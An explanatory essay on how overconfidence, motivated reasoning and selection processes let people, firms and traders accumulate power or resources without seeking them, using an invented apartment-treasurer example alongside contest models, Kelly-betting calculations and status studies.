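# How people and AI agents gain power or resources without aiming at gain

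## What needs explaining and four possible explanations

People and organisations can end up with more money, control or influence than others without setting out to get it. One explanation is that they sincerely overrate their own judgement, and so keep or take over decisions that someone else would have made better. Three competing explanations are plain self-interest, self-deception, and processes that give more to certain kinds of people regardless of what they want.

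In an invented example, Ruth lives in a block of forty flats whose owners pay into a common repair fund. When the treasurer moves away, she offers to do the accounts because she thinks the other owners would do them badly. Since she knows how much is in the fund, the owners begin to ask her which repairs it can afford. She also finds the builders, because the last ones did poor work. Six years later, only she can sign for the money, and no large job goes ahead unless she agrees. She never wanted to run the building. If asked, she would say she wanted the roof to stop leaking, and as far as she knows that would be true.

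Ruth has gained both power and resources. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through other people's actions. Ruth can get the lift replaced or leave it as it is, working through builders and neighbours. Resources are things that one can hold or lose and that serve many purposes, such as money, staff, computing time or access rights. Ruth's right to sign for the fund is a resource. Power and resources usually go together, but a trusted adviser may have a good deal of power and almost no resources.

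### What "aiming at gain" can mean

Whether Ruth aimed at any of this depends on what "aim" means. Gain may have been her conscious goal, if she wanted the post for the influence it would give her and kept quiet about it. She may have had a hidden motive, a liking for being in charge that shaped what she noticed and believed without her recognising it. Control may also have been a means to another goal, if she wanted the roof mended and signing rights were the quickest way to get it done. A goal that someone pursues because it helps to reach another is an instrumental goal, and it is convergent if it would help with a wide range of final goals, as money would. Or she may have had no such aim, and the owners may have given her work at meeting after meeting because she was the one who turned up.

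Hidden motives and the absence of any aim are easy to confuse when evolution is part of the explanation. Suppose that over many generations people with a high opinion of their own abilities won more than their share of food and mates, as one evolutionary model of contests allows, and passed the tendency on to their children. Those gains would then explain why Ruth has the tendency, but she wouldn't be seeking them herself, and everything she wants might concern the roof. Similarly, a child who likes sugar wants the sweet and need not secretly want calories, even though the liking spread because sweet foods carry energy. An evolved function is part of a trait's history, while a motive belongs to the person and should affect what she does. Someone with a hidden wish for control should cling to control even when it stops serving the building, but someone who merely inherited a high opinion of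 herself need not.

### Calibration and the three forms of overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how sure someone is and how often they turn out to be right. If Ruth gives each of ten builders an 80% chance of finishing on time, and eight of them do, she is well calibrated. Misplaced confidence means sincerely trusting one's own judgement more than its record supports. Someone who bluffs, or who takes a long shot knowing the odds, does not have misplaced confidence. Krueger and Heck point out in *The End of Overconfidence*, their review of a book by the psychologist Don Moore, that a decision can be well or badly calibrated whether the venture is risky or safe.

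*The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, distinguishes three errors that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking one is better than one is, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking one is better than others, as when a student guesses that she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being more certain than one's accuracy warrants. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile, people give ranges so narrow that fewer than half contain the true figure.

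These errors don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score yet believe they did worse than everyone else, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their score yet believe they did better. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that anyone wants to look good. Suppose everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but the quiz is easy and everyone gets 9. Each person has a gut feeling about their own score but knows that gut feelings are unreliable, so their estimate falls between the feeling and their earlier expectation. If the feeling is 9 and gets three-quarters of the weight, the estimate is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8. People know even less about how others did, so they rely more on the earlier expectation, and with equal weights they estimate the others' score at 7. (The weights are made up, but the reasoning is Moore and Healy's.) Everyone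 therefore underestimates their own score by a point and wrongly believes they beat the rest. On a hard quiz where everyone gets 1, the same weights give estimates of 2 for oneself and 3 for the others.

Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 cases along these lines. Across individuals, overestimating oneself had a modest correlation (+0.25) with placing oneself above others, or overplacement. When they averaged the estimates at each level of true score, so that only the ease of the task varied, the correlation was −0.98. Overplacement is the error that matters most for control over decisions, because anyone choosing whether to keep a decision or hand it over has to compare themselves with someone else. If Moore and Healy are right, overplacement should be more common in easy, familiar work, such as keeping accounts, than in work that everybody finds hard.

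### Four accounts of how Ruth came to be in charge

On the self-interest account, Ruth wants the gain and acts to get it, whether or not she says so. Her beliefs may be accurate. We would expect her to take on the tasks that bring influence, leave the thankless ones to others, and privately know when a neighbour would do better.

The rationalisation account also starts from a wish for gain, but the wish distorts Ruth's beliefs, so that she sincerely thinks the gain is justified. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposes that someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion searches memory for facts and rules that support it, finds some, and does not notice that a different wish would have turned up different ones. A student who hopes to do well, for example, remembers past successes more readily than failures. But in Kunda's view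 people also try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion when they cannot. So Ruth's beliefs should lean towards whatever benefits her, and most strongly where the facts or standards are vague, as the standard for a good treasurer is. The experiments in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?* (Logg, Haran and Moore) fit this prediction. Motivation inflated people's belief that they were better than average, but the effect weakened or disappeared when the standard was more specific or the trait was more clearly defined.

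According to the misplaced-confidence account, Ruth wants a good outcome and takes control because she wrongly thinks she will make the best decisions. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a sincere revolutionary who seizes power for the common good, and this account fits him, at least as he sees himself. If the account is right, we should expect Ruth to overrate herself just as much when she has nothing to gain, and to step aside once someone convinces her that another owner is better.

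In the selection account, some process rewards or keeps those who behave in a certain way, and they end up with more whatever their motives. This explanation requires no assumption about what Ruth wants. Perhaps owners' meetings give jobs to whoever volunteers. In that case, most of the treasurers in a hundred such buildings will be people like Ruth, even if volunteering is unrelated to a taste for power.

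The economist Armen Alchian gave this kind of explanation its best-known form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that economists could do without the assumption, standard in textbooks of his day, that firms choose whatever maximises their profit. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible results, and the ranges for different actions overlap, so "maximise profit" does not tell a manager what to do. Firms that make profits still stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whether the profit came from skill, habit or luck. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the highest profit possible.

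Alchian illustrated this with an extreme case in which nobody has any motive or foresight. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, because travellers on the other roads run out of petrol. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the traffic would be there instead, even if every traveller took the same road as before. He made the same point about wages. Even if every businessman told an interviewer that higher wages do not lead him to adjust his workforce, the average firm would still come to use less labour relative to capital, because firms that already did so would have lower costs and outlast the rest.

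Alchian accepted that real firms have purposes. He held that motive and foresight are enough to produce the pattern but not necessary for it. He added that firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, which spreads a practice well beyond the firms that first happened on it. He also remarked that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of the careful. The overconfident could therefore profit when uncertainty is high.

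Later economists have narrowed the claim. Blume and Easley (2007) report in *Market Competition and Selection* that traders with wrong beliefs do lose out to equally patient traders with right ones in markets where traders can bet on every possible state of the world. When some of those bets are unavailable, the result can reverse. Irrational optimists may push the price of an asset so high that accurate traders sensibly spend more now and save less, and in the long run the accurate traders vanish. Even among firms, maximising expected profit does not give the best odds of long survival, because a firm that does so pays out so much to its owners that a run of losses eventually ruins it. Selection therefore explains very little unless we name the process and what it rewards. It is also compatible with the other explanations, since a meeting that favours volunteers may put Ruth in the post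 and misplaced confidence may keep her there.

### When to keep a decision and when to hand it over

Suppose that Ruth cares only about whether repair decisions are correct, and that all of them matter equally. Let *p* be the chance she gives herself of deciding correctly and *q* the chance she gives her neighbour Tom. She should keep a decision if *p* is greater than *q* and otherwise hand it to him.

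Ruth is right 60% of the time and Tom 70%. She judges Tom's accuracy correctly but thinks her own is 75%, so she keeps the decision. The comparison comes out the same way each time, so she keeps all of the next hundred. She expects to get 75 right but gets about 60, while Tom would have got about 70. The building loses about ten good decisions, and Ruth keeps full control even though she gave no weight to having it.

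Because the rule is all or nothing, the size of her error is a poor guide to the harm it does. If she thought she was right 69% of the time, she would be overrating herself by nine points, but she would still hand everything to Tom and the error would do the building no harm. If she thought she was right 71% of the time, she would keep everything. She would also keep everything if she judged herself correctly but thought Tom was right only 55% of the time.

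A selfish Ruth keeps a decision when *p* + *v* is greater than *q*, where *v* is the value she places on control per decision, in the same units as the chance of being right. She knows that she is right 60% of the time, but any *v* above 0.10 makes her keep all hundred decisions, and she again gets about 60 right. A rationalising Ruth has the same wish for control, but it raises her estimate of her own accuracy from 60% to 75%. She then applies the unselfish rule in good faith, keeps all hundred and gets about 60 right. The minutes of the owners' meetings would be identical in all three cases. A private question about her accuracy would identify the selfish Ruth if she answered truthfully, but it would not distinguish the rationalising Ruth from the Ruth with misplaced confidence, because both would sincerely answer 75%.

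### Four tests

We need other kinds of evidence to tell the accounts apart. Four tests can supply some of it, and the table shows what each account predicts in its pure form.

| Account | Does the error also cost the person? | Does belief move when the stakes change? | Does feedback or pay for accuracy correct it? | Does the person yield to someone they think better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Rarely | No, only what the person says | There is no false belief to correct | Not if control is worth more to them |
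| Rationalisation | Sometimes, as a side effect | Yes, towards the gain | Partly, more so where facts are plain | Yes, but they seldom come to think so |
| Misplaced confidence | Often | No | Yes, if they can learn from it | Yes |
| Selection | Depends on what the process rewards | No prediction | No prediction for one person | No prediction |

If Ruth is as overconfident about the builders she hires for her own kitchen, and loses out as a result, the selfish account of her conduct looks weak. The result is weaker evidence against rationalisation, since a flattering belief that someone formed for the sake of control may also affect her private decisions. Counting the pleasure of feeling competent as a gain would make the selfish account compatible with any loss, so the test could not provide evidence against it.

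*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports an experiment on how stakes affect belief. Someone who weighs evidence rationally should end up with the same belief in whatever order the evidence arrives. Participants read information about American ballot propositions, and learned something that might bias them either before or after reading it. Learning which party tended to support a proposition had no larger effect when it came first, but having to argue a side did. Participants who had to argue for a proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it, if they learned their side after the information, and nearly 12% more likely if they learned it before. The larger gap is evidence of motivated reasoning, because participants ended up with the same information whether they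 learned their side before or after reading. A similar test for Ruth would have her rate Tom before she learns that she would lose the post if he were appointed, and compare her rating with those of treasurers who knew from the start.

The effects of feedback and pay for accuracy are harder to interpret. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and, in one case, were less overconfident. Telling them after they had seen the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements had no effect. In other experiments incentives failed, most probably because the participants knew no better method, and in one, expecting to justify a judgement made it worse. An error that persists when people are paid to be accurate may therefore be an honest mistake that they don't know how to fix. Resistance to feedback is ambiguous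 too. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) note in *Managing Self-Confidence* that, according to critics, the way people handle information about their own ability may seem biased but be consistent with rational updating. For example, after ten good years Ruth would be right not to change her mind about herself because of one bad builder.

The test of yielding depends on whom Ruth herself thinks better, so someone has to ask for her estimates first. A selfish Ruth with a *v* of 0.15 keeps control from Tom while believing that he would do better, which neither of the other two would do. Suppose a retired surveyor then moves in with a documented record of 80%. The Ruth with misplaced confidence, who rates herself at 75%, hands over control. The rationaliser looks for reasons to doubt the surveyor, but may not find any if the record is plain enough. The selfish Ruth also yields, since 0.60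 + 0.15 is less than 0.80. Everybody yields to someone overwhelmingly better, so the informative cases are those where the other person is only somewhat better.

Selection is a claim about a population, including the people who dropped out, so no test on a single person can establish it. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long period of success or of being in charge is therefore weak evidence about anyone's abilities or motives until we know how many others started out. In Ruth's case, we would need to find the owners in other buildings who once offered to do the accounts and were never asked again.

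## Overconfident competitors in fights and markets

Selection can explain why overconfident people gain power or resources only if some process rewards overconfidence. Contests over things nobody yet holds may do this, because people who overrate themselves claim prizes that people who judge themselves more accurately leave alone. Financial markets may also do this, because overconfident traders take larger risks. Researchers have built mathematical models of both.

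### A prize that nobody has claimed

The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published the best-known model of contests in *Nature* in 2011, after circulating it as a preprint in 2009. In the model, two contestants, each with a certain strength, find a prize worth *r* to either of them. Each decides whether to claim it without knowing what the other will do. If only one claims it, that contestant takes it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger takes the prize. If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

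Each contestant perceives her rival's strength with some random error, in either direction. When judging her own strength, she adds a fixed bias, *k*, which is positive if she is overconfident, zero if she is unbiased and negative if she is underconfident. She claims the prize if her own strength plus *k* is greater than her rival's perceived strength.

Suppose Ruth and Tom both want the empty storeroom in Ruth's building. Strength means the ability to win an argument in front of the other owners. Ruth's strength is 5 and Tom's is 6. The room is worth 10 to each of them, and a quarrel would subtract 4 from each one's payoff.

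| | Tom claims | Tom does not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth claims | Ruth −4, Tom 6 | Ruth 10, Tom 0 |
| Ruth does not claim | Ruth 0, Tom 10 | Ruth 0, Tom 0 |

Suppose each overrates the other by 2, so Ruth thinks Tom's strength is 8 and he thinks hers is 7. If neither has a bias, neither claims the room, and it stays empty. If Ruth has a bias of 4, she acts as though her strength were 9 and claims the room. She gets it without a quarrel, although Tom would have won if they had quarreled.

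Her bias would hurt her if Tom had underrated her, because he would then have claimed the room too. Suppose each is equally likely to overrate or underrate the other by 2, so Tom claims half the time. An unbiased Ruth also claims half the time, the four cells of the table are equally likely, and she averages (−4 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5. With a bias of 4 she always claims, and she averages 3 because she loses 4 half the time and gains 10 the other half. She loses more quarrels than before, but she more than makes up for them by getting the rooms Tom was too timid to claim. If she were the stronger of the two, the same bias would raise her average from 4 to 8, since she would never back down from a weaker rival.

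This depends on people misjudging their rivals. If Ruth and Tom could see each other's strength exactly, only the stronger would claim a prize, and no prize would go unclaimed. Overconfidence would then only lead Ruth into quarrels she was bound to lose.

In the model, contestants who collect more leave more descendants, who inherit their bias. Science News illustrated this with prehistoric people reaching for the same chunk of flint. As overconfidence spreads, its benefits shrink. In the storeroom example, two unbiased people who are equally likely to be the stronger get an average of 2.75 each. Two people with a bias of 4 always fight, and get an average of only 1 each. An unbiased person among such people would average 0.5, because she would stay out of half the fights, and fights are worth having on average when the prize is this large. So overconfidence can persist even though everybody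 would be better off if nobody were overconfident.

Someone who always claims, against rivals who also always claim, gets *r*/2 − *c* on average, which is positive only if the prize is worth more than twice the cost. Johnson and Fowler's preprint likewise required a prize of at least twice the cost, but the published conditions are weaker. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) give the thresholds as 3/2 when errors about the rival take one of two values and 0.7 when they vary continuously. At 0.7, overconfidence can evolve even if the prize is worth less than a fight costs, because many prizes have only one claimant. The threshold also depends on how common overconfidence already is. In the storeroom example, a lone overconfident newcomer does better than unbiased people if the prize is worth more than two-thirds of the cost, but the bias takes over completely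 only if the prize is worth more than twice the cost.

The model supports the selection account. Everyone in it values the prize equally, so differences in greed can't explain who ends up with more.

### False belief or bold behaviour?

The model's support for the misplaced-confidence account is less clear, because a Ruth who knew her strength was 5 but always claimed anyway would gain and lose exactly as much as the Ruth who thought it was 9. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, object that theorists in this area have paid too little attention to the difference between biased beliefs and biased outcomes. A false belief can produce the best available behaviour, depending on how the person turns beliefs into decisions, whereas biased behaviour is by definition worse than the best available.

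The way Johnson and Fowler's contestants turn beliefs into decisions is questionable. Ramírez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, describe two main criticisms of the model: valuable prizes can go to nobody because both sides decide at once, and contestants ignore both the value of the prize and the cost of a fight. Suppose that Tom has already claimed a storeroom worth 10, a quarrel over it has a cost of 4, and Ruth correctly gives herself a 45% chance of winning. She should quarrel, because she would gain 0.45 × 10 − 4 = 0.5 on average. But an unbiased contestant in Johnson and Fowler's model would stay out, because she thinks she is the weaker party. When a claim is certain to start a fight, it is worth making if the chance of winning is greater than *c*/*r*, the cost of the fight divided by the value of the prize. If the prize is worth more than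 twice the cost, that threshold is below one half, and contestants who claim only when they think they are stronger will miss some fights worth having. Overconfidence may then help them by making up for the bad rule.

Ramírez and Marshall therefore tried a better rule. In their version, one contestant reaches the prize first, and a challenger then arrives and always claims it. The owner estimates its chance of winning and fights only if that estimate is greater than *c*/*r*. Overconfidence still evolved in some circumstances. This only partly answers the objection, because they made the challengers unrealistically aggressive to keep the mathematics manageable. They acknowledge that a rational challenger would not always claim the prize.

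A more general defence is that mistakes in one direction may do much less harm than mistakes in the other. Johnson and colleagues compare biased beliefs to a smoke alarm, which engineers make so sensitive that burnt toast sometimes sets it off, because missing a fire would be far worse. Similarly, a needless claim may do less harm than a missed prize. But this shows only that people should claim more readily, which they could do while judging themselves accurately. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, argue that false beliefs are useful here only if something limits people's ability to form accurate ones. Johnson and colleagues accept this and suggest several such limits. Keeping track of probabilities and consequences is hard work, and a built-in bias may be quicker, less demanding for the brain, or easier to evolve from existing traits. These suggestions are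 plausible, but the model provides no evidence for them. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that the theory also fits the data on human optimism badly, and that some of the evidence contradicts it.

Deliberate exaggeration also does well in these contests. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, let both traits evolve in populations where people compete only with certain others, and bluffing tended to reach a higher level than overconfidence. A bluffer knows how strong she is, so her behaviour fits the self-interest account. Ramírez and Marshall also added bluffing to their model, and adopted the biologist Robert Trivers's suggestion that lying takes less effort for people who believe the lie. Under that assumption, selection favoured people who deceived themselves while deceiving others, and who would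 therefore be sincere, unlike ordinary bluffers.

### From single prizes to accumulated power

Winning a contest may also make the next one easier to win. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) reports simulations of states that fight wars over many rounds. Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor when it compares itself with others. Overconfident states came to predominate, and in one typical run the surviving states overestimated their resources about fourfold. Moderately overconfident states did best, while extremely overconfident or underconfident ones did badly. The researchers attribute part of the result to a lottery effect, in which states that attack often are like people who buy many lottery tickets. Most may lose, but those that win become large and are among the survivors at the end.

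In *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021) tested whether confidence has similar effects in people. They recruited 298 people, mostly students, at a laboratory in France and paired those with similar scores on a short quiz. The partners then separately answered 30 general-knowledge questions to earn a joint prize. Before they divided it, each partner privately saw a coloured ball that indicated, with 75% accuracy, whether they had outperformed the other. One partner had to take 70% of the prize and the other 30%. If both claimed the larger share, they had three minutes to argue by text, after which the prize shrank to nothing over 30 seconds.

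When the two partners saw different signals, the one with the encouraging signal got more on average than the other. When both saw encouraging signals, they received less of the original prize than pairs who both saw discouraging ones. The storeroom example has the same pattern, where confidence helps one person against an unbiased rival but hurts everyone when everyone is confident. The experiment also supports one step of the misplaced-confidence account, because the researchers used the random part of the signal to separate the effect of belief from that of personality. Participants who believed they had contributed more took more, and the difference in belief did not come from a wish for money. But trusting a signal that is right three times out of four is reasonable, so their confidence was not really misplaced, and the experiment is evidence about what confidence does once people have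 it.

### Two traders and a favourable bet

Traders aim at gain, so they don't acquire resources by accident. But if an accurate trader and an overconfident one want money equally, we can ask whether misplaced confidence alone makes the overconfident one richer.

Suppose that both traders can repeatedly bet at even money on an event with a 60% chance of happening, so they gain their stake if they win and lose it if they don't. They use the Kelly rule, which the engineer John Kelly worked out in 1956. Under this rule, a gambler stakes the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, that fraction is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning. The accurate trader believes that *p* is 0.6 and stakes 20% of her wealth each round. The overconfident trader believes it is 0.75 and stakes 50%.

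On average the overconfident trader does better. Her expected wealth grows by 0.6 × 50% − 0.4 × 50% = 10% a round, while the accurate trader's grows by 4%. But wealth multiplies from round to round, and losing half of it takes more than a 50% gain to undo. The typical result over many rounds therefore depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor:

- Accurate trader: 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ +0.020
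- Overconfident trader: 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.034

If an accurate trader and an overconfident trader each start with £1 and win 60 of 100 bets, the accurate trader ends up with about £7.50 and the overconfident trader with about 3p. But the overconfident trader's expected wealth is higher, at about £13,800 compared with about £50, because a few very lucky overconfident traders would become extremely rich.

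If 1,000 traders of each kind make 100 separate bets each, about three-quarters of the overconfident ones lose money, compared with fewer than one in five of the accurate ones. But an overconfident trader who wins 70 bets has more than £1,900, and an accurate trader needs 74 wins to reach that amount. About 25 overconfident traders should reach it, but only two or three accurate ones. Someone who interviewed the richest traders would meet almost only overconfident ones, and might conclude that self-belief makes people rich.

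Overconfident traders would not remain the richest forever. An overconfident trader has to win about 68% of her bets to be ahead of an accurate trader with the same luck, and a win rate that high becomes rarer as the number of bets grows. With 1,000 traders on each side, the accurate ones would probably catch up at the very top after roughly 400 rounds. The result also depends on traders betting on separate events. If everyone bet on the same events, all the overconfident traders would have the same wealth, and most likely they would all be poor. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes a related model in which everyone thinks the market is wrong and bets accordingly. Wealth also becomes very unequal in that model, with far more extremely rich people than a bell curve would predict.

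The example supports a combination of misplaced confidence, which explains why the overconfident traders stake so much, and selection, which explains why we find so many of them at the top. The self-interest account adds nothing, since both kinds of trader want money. The error also clearly leaves the typical overconfident trader worse off.

### When overconfidence helps a trader survive

Overconfidence can make even the typical trader richer if she would otherwise be too cautious. Suppose that two traders dislike risk enough to stake only half of what the Kelly rule recommends. The accurate one stakes 10%, half of the correct Kelly stake of 20%, and her average log growth is about 0.015. The other wrongly believes that the chance of winning is 0.7, for which the Kelly stake is 40%, so she stakes 20%. This is the best stake for long-run growth, and her average log growth is about 0.020.

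De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann used a similar mechanism in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991). "Noise traders" trade on mistaken beliefs, in this case about how widely an asset's returns vary. Those who underestimate this variation, a form of overprecision, hold more of the risky asset and collect more of the extra return it pays. The economists showed that such traders could earn more than accurate ones and come to hold most of the wealth, despite taking too much risk and spending too much. But the economists assumed that noise traders' purchases do not affect prices, so the extra return stays available however much the overconfident traders buy.

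Whether excessive optimism or pessimism is profitable depends on how much traders dislike risk. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023) reports that wealth ends up with excessively optimistic traders if everyone is more cautious than a Kelly gambler, and with excessively pessimistic ones if traders don't mind risk at all. Beliefs were most accurate in the long run when traders were as cautious as a Kelly gambler. *Wealth share analysis with "fundamentalist/chartist" heterogeneous agents* (2014) describes simulations by Chen and Huang in which attitudes to risk mattered more for long-term survival than accurate forecasting.

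Kyle and Wang found a different advantage, closer to the one in the storeroom example. In *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (1997), two informed traders compete to profit from the same information, and their own buying moves the price. Suppose a share sells for £12 less than it is worth, and the price rises by £1 for every thousand shares they buy between them. If both judge its value correctly, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by £8, and each makes 4,000 × £4 = £16,000. If one trader instead thinks the gap is £15, and her rival knows she will trade on that belief, she buys 6,000 shares and he buys only 3,000 to avoid driving the price up further. She makes £18,000 and he makes £9,000.

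If both traders are overconfident, each buys 5,000 shares and makes only £10,000. (The figures are invented, but the mechanism is Kyle and Wang's.) An accurate trader facing an overconfident one makes even less, £9,000, so a trader earns more by being overconfident whether or not the rival is, even though both would earn more if both were accurate. But overconfidence raises a trader's profit only if the rival knows about it. If the rival kept buying 4,000 shares because he did not know she was overconfident, she would buy 5,500 and make £13,750, less than if she had been accurate.

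Kyle and Wang point out that two investment funds in this position could both want to hire overconfident managers. A fund's owners may knowingly select such a manager out of self-interest, while she sincerely believes in her own judgement.

### When accurate traders win

Blume and Easley found, by contrast, that accurate traders win when they can bet on every possible state of the world. Alvaro Sandroni reached the same result independently in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), and the two Kelly traders show why. When the 60% event happens, the accurate trader's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 and the overconfident trader's by 1.5, so the ratio of their wealth is multiplied by 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. This equals the ratio of the probabilities they gave the event, 0.6/0.75. When the event doesn't happen, the ratio is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which equals 0.4/0.25.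 Each round therefore shifts wealth towards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened. Over many rounds this favours the accrate trader, and the logarithm of the ratio rises by about 0.054 a round on average, the difference between the traders' growth rates of +0.020 and −0.034.

Blume and Easley, and also Sandroni, showed that a version of this holds even for traders who do not use the Kelly rule, regardless of how much they dislike risk. The conditions are demanding, since the traders must be equally patient, choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and face prices that respond to their trades. Under these conditions, selection works against misplaced confidence, and the cautious but overconfident trader from the earlier example loses her advantage.

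The trader who seems most reasonable does not necessarily do best in a market. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) describes traders who see a partly informative public signal. A trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as noise may survive, while one who greatly overrates it disappears. Early mistakes can also have lasting effects on traders who learn from experience. In simulations in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), traders who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability could coexist as long as the possibilities they started with included the true one. But their starting beliefs affected how they traded while they were learning, and therefore how wealth was eventually divided between them.

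## Overconfidence and status in groups

A market can favour accurate traders because every bet eventually wins or loses. Colleagues and neighbours often have to choose whom to listen to before anyone knows who is right, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. They have to judge people by their behaviour, and someone who wrongly thinks she is good at a job may behave much like someone who is good at it.

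Psychologists use "status" to mean the respect and influence that a group gives one of its members. Ruth has status if the other owners turn to her when the boiler fails and then do what she suggests. Status is therefore a source of power, but nobody can simply take it. If overconfident people have more of it, other people must have given it to them.

### Do groups give overconfident people more status?

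Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) proposed in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* that people so often think they are better than others because the belief helps them gain status. In one of six studies testing this, pairs of participants marked American cities on a map without borders, first alone and then together. Each participant estimated how well they had done compared with other people, and afterwards rated their partner's status. Among people who had done equally well, those who placed themselves higher also got higher status ratings.

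This result could arise simply because a short test is an imperfect measure of ability. Suppose that Ruth and Tom each place ten cities correctly. Ruth usually gets twelve and had a bad day, while Tom usually gets eight and was lucky. If each expects their usual score, Ruth looks overconfident by two cities and Tom looks underconfident by two, although both judge their own ability correctly. A partner who notices that Ruth knows more geography will rightly look up to her. Measured overconfidence would then correlate with status even if people gained no status by overrating themselves.

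Another of the studies avoids this problem. The researchers gave 242 business students a list of historical names, events and literary works, some of them invented, such as "Queen Shaddock" and "Galileo Lovano", and asked which ones they recognised. A student who claims to know Queen Shaddock can't be drawing on real knowledge that the test missed. At the end of the semester, the students who had claimed to recognise the most invented items had the highest status in their project teams. But the list can't distinguish students who sincerely thought they recognised an item from those who wanted to seem well read, so it may partly measure bluffing. It also measures overestimation, whereas the map task measured overplacement.

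Neither study shows that overconfidence caused the status, because students who were rich, popular or used to being in charge might have had more of both. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which they gave randomly chosen participants false feedback that raised their opinions of their own ability. These participants gained more status than the rest, although they were no more wealthy, able or ambitious on average.

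This is the most useful of the six studies for the misplaced-confidence account. The researchers planted the false belief, so it can't have come from a wish for status, and the participants who held it were not bluffing. The study shows that a sincere mistake about oneself is enough to raise one's standing with others, but it doesn't show where such mistakes come from outside the laboratory. Ruth's high opinion of her bookkeeping might be an honest error, or she might have formed it because she liked being in charge, and the owners would defer to her either way.

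### Why overconfident people look competent

To find out what the other members were responding to, Anderson and colleagues recorded people working together and used lens analysis, a method devised by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. We can't see someone's ability directly, so we infer it from cues such as how much they talk. A lens analysis measures how strongly each cue is related to the trait and how strongly it is related to observers' judgements of that trait. A cue can mislead observers if they rely on it heavily but it is only weakly related to the trait.

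Suppose the owners in Ruth's building judge competence only by how much someone speaks at meetings. In this invented example, speaking time has a correlation of 0.6 with perceived competence, 0.2 with real skill and 0.5 with overconfidence. Perceived competence will then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 with skill and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with overconfidence. Although the owners are trying to find the most skilful person, their judgments correlate much more strongly with overconfidence than with skill.

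Anderson and colleagues found that overconfident participants spoke more, used a confident and factual tone, offered more information and answers, and seemed calm and relaxed. They looked competent as a result, and signalled ability more convincingly than people who really had it. They did not generally boast. Someone who believes she knows the answers would naturally behave this way, without planning to impress anyone.

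The same behaviour can affect what a group decides. In *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009), Anderson and Gavin Kilduff watched small groups solve mathematics problems. For 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed. Members with dominant personalities offered more answers and seemed more competent to their groups and to outside observers, even after the researchers accounted for actual ability. If Ruth is always the first to name a builder, she may be choosing the builders before anyone has given her that authority.

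### When the group learns the truth

In the 2012 studies, groups had little opportunity to discover how good anyone was. If people lost status once their overconfidence was revealed, overconfidence would be a poor route to lasting power. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore tested this in three studies, reported in *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (2013). Participants learned how well the overconfident people had actually done, and on the whole still thought well of them.

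The small damage from exposure is easier to understand when the overconfident person is compared with someone equally good but more modest. Suppose the owners give Ruth 8 out of 10 for competence, then lower this to 6 after seeing the accounts. If Tom does the accounts equally well but never seemed sure of himself, they may give him 5 throughout. Ruth has lost standing but still ranks above him. She also had extra influence until the owners saw the accounts, and may have used it to get the right to sign for the fund.

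In other experiments, people judged overconfidence more harshly. Tenney and colleagues, in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), asked participants to assess possible collaborators and advisers, some overconfident and some cautious. At first, participants preferred the overconfident ones. After learning how everyone had performed, they thought worse of those who had put their confidence into words than of the cautious ones, but they still preferred those who had shown confidence only through their manner. Others can check a statement such as "I'm sure I got nine out of ten", but someone who only speaks calmly and sits up straight has made no specific claim and can deny having misled anyone.

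This fits the earlier results fairly well, since the overconfident people Anderson and colleagues recorded mostly showed their confidence through their behaviour. It also suggests that a group that asks its members for numerical forecasts, and later checks them against what happened, should penalise overconfidence more than one that relies on general impressions, like Ruth's neighbours, who have never asked her for a forecast.

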